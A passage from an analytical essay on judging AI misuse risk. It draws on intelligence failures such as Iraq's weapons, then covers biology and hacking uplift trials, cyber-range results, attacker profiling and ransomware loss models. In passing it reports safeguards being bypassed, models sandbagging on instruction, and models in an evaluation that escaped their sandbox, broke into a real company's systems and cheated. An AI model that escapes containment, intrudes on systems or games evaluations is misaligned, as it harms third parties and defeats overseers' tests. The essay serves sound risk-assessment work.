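Even if the agencies had considered the idea that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, they might not have accepted it. Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that there were none, and some senior officials still believed Iraq had them when the invasion began. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, had expected to find more than he did, according to PBS (2004).

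The agencies also based uncertain judgements on other uncertain judgements. They thought Iraq was making chemical weapons again mainly because satellite images showed distinctive tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, but these ones may have been there for water supply or firefighting. Analysts inferred that the trucks were again moving chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant Iraq had already issued the weapons to its forces, and that it must therefore have made more in the past year. If each step had been 80% likely given the one before, the conclusion would have been only about 51% likely.

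The Americans more than doubled their imaging of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, which probably explains part of the apparent increase in truck activity. Many of the analysts did not know about the extra imaging. An AI company that doubles its monitoring could make the same mistake by treating the extra cases it finds as a rise in misuse.

The separate weapons estimates were not independent either. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up, probably to gain asylum. One chemical weapons analyst said he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme until Curveball's reports persuaded them otherwise. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

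The commission blamed poor information and poor analysis, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can’t Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that this put all the responsibility on the analysts and made passive victims of the political leaders who had ordered the intelligence and presented it to the public. The objection has some force, because the commission itself described analysts who thought certain ideas too disreputable to publish, and officials can shape such a climate without ordering anyone to change a report.

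### Would a single rule have worked?

Two simple rules for judging an unused capability are to assume the worst and to wait for proof. The table applies each rule to the three cases and to the earlier estimate of Iraq's nuclear programme.

| Case | Assume the worst | Wait for proof |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1972–1989 | Right about the scale, wrong about intercontinental warheads | No reliable idea of the scale until a defector arrived |
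| Aum Shinrikyo, before 1995 | Right about the group, but wrong about a great many harmless ones | Proof comes when people die |
| Iraq's nuclear programme, 1990 | Closer to the truth | Badly wrong |
| Iraq, 2002 | Badly wrong | Closer to the truth |

Neither rule handles all of the cases, and each failed once on Iraq between 1990 and 2002. Someone who learned only from 1990 would have been wrong in 2002, which is roughly what happened to the American agencies. People who correct for their last mistake by leaning the other way will do well only if the next case resembles the last one.

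The rules to assume the worst and to wait for proof are also less definite than they sound. Assuming the worst about Aum would have meant assuming it about every similar group, so the police would not have known where to start. Waiting for proof leaves open who has to prove what. American policy required Iraq to show that it had disarmed, which may be a sensible demand for diplomats to make, but the commission thought that analysts should have kept a more neutral standard when deciding what was true.

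Analysts would have done better to separate capability from intent, as Singer's formula does, and to state how good the evidence was for each. In 2002 an honest analyst could have written that Saddam probably wanted these weapons and had hidden them before, but that there was very little recent evidence he had any. That statement would have been correct whether or not the search found weapons. It would also have made the president's decision harder, because he would have had to choose how much risk to accept without relying on the agencies' "high confidence". People who assess AI models can make the same separation by reporting what a model did in tests, what is known about who would want to misuse it, and how hard anyone has looked for misuse.

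These cases can't show whether underestimates are more common than overestimates. They are famous because the experts were wrong and a defection, a criminal investigation or an invasion later revealed the truth. Governments rarely appoint a commission to study an estimate that was right. The 2002 estimate was right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed, but hardly anyone remembers that. Other mistakes never come to light. A group that tries to make a weapon and quietly gives up may leave no trace, and an exaggerated estimate of a country's weapons can stand for decades if nobody invades. To learn how often such judgements are wrong, and in which direction, someone would have to collect estimates without knowing how they turned out and then check every one.

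## Measuring what a model could do for an attacker

Evaluators can run an AI model to see what it does, whereas Western agencies had to estimate the Soviet weapons programme from an accident and a few defectors. Evaluators usually estimate a model's danger in six steps. They name a harm, break it into tasks, choose safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, get the model's best performance on them, compare people who have the model with people who have ordinary tools, and add a margin for later improvement. A mistake at any step can make the model look more or less dangerous than it is.

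### From a named harm to an estimate

Defining a harm includes saying how large it is and who might cause it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and counted only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. They assumed attackers with a little relevant education, which for biology meant at least one college-level course but no degree in the subject. Limits like these make a result clear but narrow. A model that can't help a beginner hurt a hundred people might still help the beginner hurt five, or help a trained chemist hurt thousands. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), therefore lists the attacker's existing resources among the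 things evaluators should specify.

Evaluators then divide the attack into stages. Gupta and colleagues used stages such as acquiring materials, production and delivery, and had experts grade each one. How much a model helps an attacker depends heavily on which stage it helps with. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four of them but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth. The whole attack has about a 0.7% chance of success. A model that makes the four easy stages certain raises the overall chance to 1%, while a model that only raises the hard stage from 1% to 10% raises the overall chance to almost 7%. Averaging the scores for the five stages would wrongly rank the first model as more dangerous. The list of stages can also be wrong if it leaves out something that stops most real attackers or includes something a model could find a way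 around.

Nobody can safely test a model on the real dangerous tasks, so evaluators use stand-ins, such as a harmless virus, a simulated company network, or a written plan that experts grade and nobody carries out. A stand-in is often easier than the real task, because the testers supply the equipment and there are no police to avoid. It can also be harder, for example if a real attacker could hire help.

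Evaluators have to work to get a model's best performance. According to the 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and split up a job) raised success on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. An evaluator who tested the model without a scaffold would have underestimated what a determined user could get from it. Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a test with them off, like SecureBio's, is still relevant to a well-guarded model.

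Comparing a model with ordinary tools requires a control group. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, some people planned an attack with only a search engine, and others had the model from the start. Another group planned without the model one day and revised their plans with it the next, because a model might be better at fixing a plan than at writing one.

A control group that has only a search engine shows the effect of AI as a whole. A company about to release a model may care more about what it adds to the models people already have, but that comparison can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 30% over the one before, each release may look tolerable, but together they make success 3.7 times as likely.

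Finally, evaluators leave a margin for improvement, because users may find better tools for a model after its release and its successor may soon follow. In 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every eight months or faster. Suppose a model can manage one-hour tasks and evaluators think that eight-hour tasks would be dangerous. That is three doublings away, so the margin is two years at that pace but only one year if the doubling time is four months. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again later and restrict it. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so its margin has to cover whatever anyone does with it afterwards.

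### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only be bad luck. For its 2025 report, AISI generally ran each task ten times per model. A model that succeeds on 26% of its attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. After a hundred failures in a row, evaluators can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3%. But someone who can make a hundred independent attempts at a 3% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred attempts is realistic for some kinds of hacking, where a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm, but much less realistic for laboratory work.

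These figures account only for chance variation. Poor elicitation could make all hundred attempts fail for the same reason, and running a hundred more would not correct for that.

Developers still rely on tests that a model failed when they argue that it is safe because it can't cause a certain harm. They reason that the harm requires a certain task, that the model can't help anyone do that task even when experts try hard to make it, and that releasing the model therefore doesn't make the harm more likely. This argument is attractive because, if it works, the developer doesn't need to rely on anything else, including safeguards or users' good intentions.

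Several conditions must hold before a model's failure at a task shows that it could not help an attacker cause harm. The harm must require that task. The test must be no harder than the real task, or failing it would prove little. The evaluators must have tried at least as hard as attackers will, which includes retraining the model if attackers could do that. They must also have considered what a person and the model can do together, since a skilled person may be able to correct the mistakes that made the model fail alone. Models may also perform differently when they recognise a test. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. Someone also has to repeat the tests before better tools could make the model able to do the task.

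Showing that a model couldn't help with an attack has become harder, because it requires a test that is easier than the attack but that the model still fails. Written exams used to be the easiest way to do this. Answering questions about virology is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that failed the exam was very unlikely to be much help with the weapon. Leading models now beat experts on such exams, so evaluators need harder tests, which usually means slow and expensive trials with people.

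AI companies commonly set capability thresholds in their safety policies and promise stronger safeguards if a model crosses one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it could not confidently rule out that the model could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The company warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Anthropic was running out of ways to show that a model had not crossed the threshold, but this does not mean that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

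Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons the same month that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is slightly too strong as a general claim, since a few simple tests would show that a model from 2019 is no use to a weapons programme, but it is much closer to the truth for the leading models of 2026.

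### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

In biology, the results depend heavily on whether the task is written or practical. AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions (a protocol) for recreating a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

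That is a large effect, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* misreported it as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a 54% chance of success, which is 2.7 times as likely. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of probabilities only when success is rare.

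*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect on other work at a computer. Ten people without a technical background answered biology questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

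The largest trial of hands-on work had a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks were harmless substitutes for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were turned off, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

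Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped, because so few people finished. The designers had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of no significant effect therefore falls well short of showing that models had no effect.

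Other measurements from the trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the proportion of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, so this estimate deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

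These results don't conflict with AISI's, since a good protocol is only one of the things a beginner needs. If a model raises the chance of having a workable protocol from 20% to 54%, and one in ten beginners with such a protocol can carry it out, the chance of finishing rises from 2% to 5.4%. In a trial with about 76 people in each group, that would mean one or two successes without the model and four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

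The protocol may also have mattered less in the laboratory because people had eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Someone who starts with poor instructions from a website can find better ones by the second week. People with models ordered their first materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to order the right ones. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner may not know enough to notice.

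Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. This somewhat supports the idea that hands-on skill is a real barrier, though Brent and McKelvey think people overrate it. But cell culture, which is supposed to depend on that kind of skill, was much easier for beginners than the researchers had expected, even without a model. The barrier seems to be real for some tasks and weak for others, and the experts who helped plan the trial could not reliably tell which.

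The trial left out some difficulties a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they were beginners with four hours of training in how to use a model, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

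Later evidence is patchy. Gupta and colleagues found in July 2026 that some plans written with a model's help contained instructions as good as an expert's, but they confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. They studied written plans, so their results don't show what happens in a laboratory. Transformer quotes an AISI finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, but showing uplift also requires a success rate for people who had no model. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people with and without a model, but on a much smaller scale.

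Nobody appears to have published a large laboratory trial of the models released in 2026, or one with experienced biologists as participants. This is a serious gap because the best evidence about practical work comes from beginners using models now well over a year old. In SecureBio's newer tests, leading models matched PhD biologists on well-documented procedures. A modest effect in 2025 is a reasonable starting point for estimating the effect now, but the estimate should be higher and much less certain.

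### Breaking into a simulated company

In hacking, the stand-in can be much closer to the real task, because attacking a simulated network takes the same kinds of software and commands as attacking a real one. AISI builds such networks, known as cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

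The results came out on 1 December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

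Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

The result is unlikely to be luck, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. The result also shows the danger of treating an earlier model's failures as a safety margin. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and anyone who inferred that the next models would struggle would have been badly wrong. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer. However, twelve runs on one network provide little evidence about how the success rate would vary across other networks.

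Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three ways the test differed from a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. With the safeguards on, a member of the public would presumably get much less help, unless they found a way around them. The setup error makes it harder to tell how the models would have done from the intended starting point.

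The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference. AISI has said that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model whose activity is easy to detect for 15 hours can succeed on such a range but fail on a network that a security team is monitoring.

Another test, on real software and hardware, gave less extreme results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

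Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that even a very good benchmark score would leave most of the question of risk unanswered. Risk depends on how often attackers use a capability and how much damage they do with it, and a benchmark measures only part of the first. They proposed that attackers might adopt an AI tool because it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise, or helps them get past defences.

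Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study looked at models as assistants that answer attackers' technical questions, which they judged only a moderate risk. They illustrated their general argument with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models write convincing emails. Another group's count fell sharply that spring when a provider of free web domains shut down, which suggests that writing the emails had never been the hard part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the suggestion that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a benchmark that rewarded polished writing would have measured the wrong skill.

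Their logic still holds, since no test of a model can count the people who want to misuse it. But Zero Energy gives much stronger reasons to expect adoption than anything available in 2025. The cost is low, at less than $17,000 for a hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. An attacker could do those runs in parallel, and the model needed no human help once it had started. Those are three of the four reasons. Zero Energy couldn't test the fourth, getting past defences, because its network had no defenders.

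The same change has made some of the evidence for scepticism out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI models from 2025. The models generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with a model than for novices without one, but almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without a model. Half of the people with models also had requests refused. The trial was good evidence about 2025 models as assistants, but a trial of assistants will underestimate the danger if a model can carry out the whole attack, because the skill of the person using it then matters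 much less.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and moved between systems to get information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident shows that models can compromise a real company's systems as well as simulated ones, though it isn't a case of misuse because no person had asked for the break-in.

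The lesson from phishing still applies after a break-in. A criminal who gets into a company's network has to turn that access into money without being caught, and Zero Energy did not test whether a model can help with that.

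## Estimating who might use the capability

Evaluators can't tell how dangerous a capability is until they specify who would use it. The most worrying actor is often the one who lacks only what the model supplies. GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at breaking into a simulated company might put a whole attack within a novice's reach, while a criminal gang that already breaks into companies would mostly save time and wages. In biology, a model that writes good laboratory instructions gives a novice something new, but the novice still lacks a laboratory. A state laboratory has the equipment and probably already employs people who could write the instructions.

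### What an actor has and what is still missing

CSIS pictures an actor's path to causing harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The rungs are what the actor needs, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs, AI adds others, and the rest are still missing.

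A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so an ordinary person with a chatbot is still far from being able to build a bomb. A state with nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has much of what it would need. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog's argument that AI could lower the remaining barriers of technical and tacit knowledge for such a state.

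In August 2026, researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs and got 16 working viruses. The work required experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so this kind of AI helps a well-equipped laboratory far more than a novice. According to CSIS, help for an actor who could already cause the harm still matters if it makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

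The ladder wrongly suggests that each rung brings an actor equally closer to the capability. Someone who lacks only fissile material may be further from a bomb than someone who lacks five things that money can buy. Listing what an actor lacks, and how they might get it, is more useful than counting rungs.

### Describing the actor before the test

Zhang proposes a standard way to describe an attacker, using six attributes with four or five tiers each. The table gives the lowest and highest tiers of each attribute and Zhang's two worked examples: a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and a five-person gang of cybercriminals.

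| Attribute | Lowest and highest tiers | Researcher | Gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing apps; redefines what is possible | Runs their own copy of a model (2 of 5) | Builds tools around models (3 of 5) |
| Domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | Some specific expertise (3 of 5) | Knows the concepts (2 of 5) |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster; an institution of 100 or more | Alone (1 of 5) | A few people with an informal leader (2 of 5) |
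| Infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | Access to a university laboratory (2 of 4) | Its own purpose-built systems (3 of 4) |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | One to six months (4 of 5) | A day to a week (2 of 5) |

These two actors need different tests, even though an evaluator might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang would recruit participants with expertise and test whether a model helps them plan. The gang knows little about its targets, so the test should measure whether a model speeds up research on them. The six scales allow 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test, so evaluators still have to decide which actors matter.

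The money tiers have the best evidence because they are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about $69 million. The evidence on time is weaker. Only 272 of 1,360 American terrorism cases had usable dates, and for hacking, Zhang had to use the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed instead of the time they spent planning.

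Zhang's own examples show how easy it is to assign the wrong tier. The researcher's written description mentions little experience beyond consumer apps, which is tier 1 for technical sophistication, but the researcher is coded as tier 2. The gang rents its infrastructure but is coded in the tier for actors who own and control theirs. An evaluator who followed the codes would give the test participants better tools than the written descriptions justify.

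Company policies are much vaguer than this. Zhang read the safety policies that 12 AI developers had published by April 2026. Magic's policy described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft's referred to a "low-skilled actor" without defining the term, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor. Two companies could therefore both report that their models gave attackers little help, even though they had tested for quite different attackers.

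Zhang wants developers to fix the profile before testing begins. A developer would publish the profile in its safety policy and, when releasing a model, explain how each test matched the profile. An outside auditor would check this, and a public registry would record the profile with a date. Researchers in medicine and economics register trials in advance because choosing what to report after seeing the results can make them look better than they are. If a model helped experienced biologists a great deal but novices hardly at all, a developer who picked the profile after testing could truthfully publish only the result for novices. Registration wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a weak attacker from the start, but outsiders could see the choice and object to it.

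### Adding intent to the profile

All six attributes describe an attacker's means. Zhang calls the researcher ideologically committed and says the gang wants money, but neither motive is included in the code. A seventh scale for strength of intent would add little, because an evaluator who imagines someone carrying out an attack has already assumed that the person wants to. The profile lacks the person's aim and the number of real people who fit the description and would attempt an attack in a given year. An evaluator needs that number for the population calculation and can use the aim to narrow the list of harms, since a gang that lives on ransom payments has little reason to start an epidemic.

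Without an attack to learn from, analysts have to estimate that number from what people have done, said and tried to obtain. Past attacks by other means show who is willing to kill or steal, and roughly how many such people there are. This works well for ransomware, where the gangs already exist, but less well for biological weapons. The European plotters may have used cheap methods because they could afford nothing else, or because knives and homemade bombs suited them. A model that made a more elaborate attack affordable might tempt them if they had lacked money, but not if they preferred simple weapons. Counting past attackers also leaves out everyone who would act only if attacking were easier.

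Stated aims can reveal a wish that has not yet led to action. Aum's leader was predicting an apocalypse before his group tried to cause one. But hardly any of the many preachers who predict an apocalypse make nerve agents. Governments also understate or exaggerate their weapons programmes. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding its programme, and Saddam Hussein let his rivals believe he still had weapons that he had destroyed.

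A failed attempt is better evidence than a statement of intent, because the people involved have spent money and taken risks. Aum persisted after its biological failures, but outsiders missed this evidence. The failures that come to light probably involve unusually careless people. People who quietly gave up because an attack was too hard are easier to miss, and a better model might lead them to try again.

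Attempts to obtain tools often come before any attack, but most tools have innocent uses, as Iraq's aluminium tubes did. Suppose that one in 100,000 buyers of some piece of equipment plans an attack, and that 90% of these attackers and 1% of the other buyers show a suspicious pattern of purchases. Only about one in 1,100 of the suspicious buyers would be planning an attack. Requests to an AI model, such as those from the scientists whom Anthropic blocked, are a newer form of the same evidence and have the same weakness. AI may also reduce the number of purchases and people that a secret project needs, leaving investigators less to find.

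All four kinds of evidence concern what people wanted when an attack was hard, and more people can come to want it once it is easier. Suppose an attack costs a gang $5,000 to attempt and earns $100,000 when it works. At a 3% chance of success, the gang loses $2,000 per attempt on average. A model that doubled the chance to 6% would turn that loss into a $1,000 gain, making the attack worth trying even for people whose values had not changed. A reasonable estimate would therefore start with the number of people who have attacked by other means, multiply it by the share who would switch, and add a separate allowance for newcomers, which will usually be the least certain part.

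### A worked example: ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on these questions for hacking. They built models of nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a state that steals military secrets. Each model has the same form:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

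The most detailed example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with about $1 million in resources, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. In the baseline, AI gives the gangs no real help.

To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then estimated that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of that smaller group both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the gangs still remaining get in through flaws in internet-facing software. That leaves about ten gangs.

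Three rough calculations put the number of attempts per year at 150, based on a gang's working hours; 350, based on records of past successes; and 400, based on the income needed to keep a gang together. The final estimate of 200 gives most weight to the working hours.

To carry out an attack, the gang must succeed at every one of several steps. The five main uncertain steps have baseline chances of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to about 11%. A few other steps are nearly certain to succeed, and Murray and colleagues put the overall chance at about 10%. About 30% of victims then pay.

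| Input | Value | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (range 1 to 40) | Partly measured, from reported counts and surveys joined by assumptions |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | Judged |
| Chance that the attack works | About 10% | Judged, with industry reports as a guide |
| Chance that the victim pays | About 30% | Largely measured, from industry figures |
| AI models' benchmark scores | 55% and 12.5% on two tests | Measured |
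| Effect of those scores on the other inputs | Varies | Judged |

Multiplying the central values gives 2,000 attempts, 200 successful attacks and 60 payments a year. If each payment is about $100,000, the amount the gangs hope for, ransoms total about $6 million a year. This excludes the victims' recovery costs, which are also part of the model. The estimate is very uncertain, since the low ends of the ranges for gangs and attempts give 75 attempts a year and the high ends give 20,000.

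To estimate what AI changes, Murray and colleagues tied the inputs to two benchmarks, one made of security puzzles and the other of real software flaws. They asked experts to suppose that a model could solve a certain task and all the easier ones, and then to estimate the number of gangs or the chance that a step would succeed. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

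With the AI of late 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in email fraud by amateurs. Expected losses were even higher with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task, and that estimate is probably a better guide to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Losses appeared to fall for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the method. The experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average. These two results are therefore poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

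Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities for the steps differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, but their discussion suggests it is also because the quantities depend largely on what criminals would choose to do, which a better hacking benchmark would not resolve. Some said that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business isn't technical, and noted that LockBit, once the largest operation, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone. They also disagreed about whether gangs would want to make many more attacks, since this might attract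 too much attention.

### Limits of the calculation

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to explain what such models still lack. Three of its authors also worked on the ransomware model.

One difficulty is that the inputs depend on one another. Cox raised the same objection to the older risk formula. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume none of them are. The ransomware model handles this better, because the experts judged each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded. But the number of gangs in the model doesn't grow when attacks become more profitable, unless an expert happened to allow for this.

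The risk model also covers only a single point in time. It leaves out how defenders would respond and assumes that attackers can use an AI system without any safeguards, so it may overestimate AI's effect. But nine scenarios cover only part of what hackers do, so adding them up would understate the total. Jackson and colleagues think that many current risk models give something like a lower bound for this reason. That makes them more useful for comparing dangers than for showing that an AI system is safe.

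Nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases. Ransomware forecasts are easier to check because attacks are common, but sources disagree widely about the damage, and attackers rarely publicise their failures. As more criminals use AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare, so the baseline will get harder to estimate. Language models used as experts may also share the blind spots of the systems whose risks they are estimating.

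A latent misuse capability is even harder to model. The ransomware estimate uses the number of existing gangs as a baseline and adjusts it for the effect of AI. If nobody has ever attempted an attack, the baseline is zero, which causes the same problem as a zero for intent in Singer's formula. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. Analysts would have to estimate the number of attackers using only the indirect evidence of intent.

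The exercise can be useful even when the total is little better than a guess. When a formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the answer, so the inputs with the widest ranges are most worth investigating. For ransomware, the number of gangs has a wider range than the number of attempts. Two models may also give different expected losses but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce the loss most. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more to a decision than getting the total right.

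## What the absence of reported misuse shows

If people were already using an AI model to cause serious harm, somebody might notice and report it, so a year without reports is some evidence that nobody is doing so. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such misuse would have been to be reported. The same reasoning applied when inspectors found no hidden weapons in Iraq.

### What a quiet year is worth

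Suppose an analyst thinks it 50% likely that a certain kind of misuse is under way, and a year passes without a report. If there is no misuse, silence is certain, leaving false alarms aside. If there is misuse, with a 30% chance of coming to light within a year, silence is still 70% likely. The estimate should then fall to

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

If the chance of detection were 90%, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 9%. If it were 5%, the estimate would barely change, falling to about 49%. Two analysts who agree that there have been no reports can therefore reach very different conclusions if they disagree about how likely misuse was to be detected.

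More quiet years should lower the estimate further, but often by less than expected. If the chance of detection is 30% in each year, independently of the others, five quiet years lower the estimate to 14%. Suppose instead that the misuser, if there is one, is equally likely to use a monitored service, where the chance of detection is 60% a year, or a private copy of a model, where it is zero. The average is still 30%, and one quiet year still lowers the estimate to 41%. Five quiet years almost rule out a misuser on the monitored service, but they are no evidence about one with a private copy. The estimate therefore falls only to 34% after five years, and no number of quiet years can bring it below 33%.

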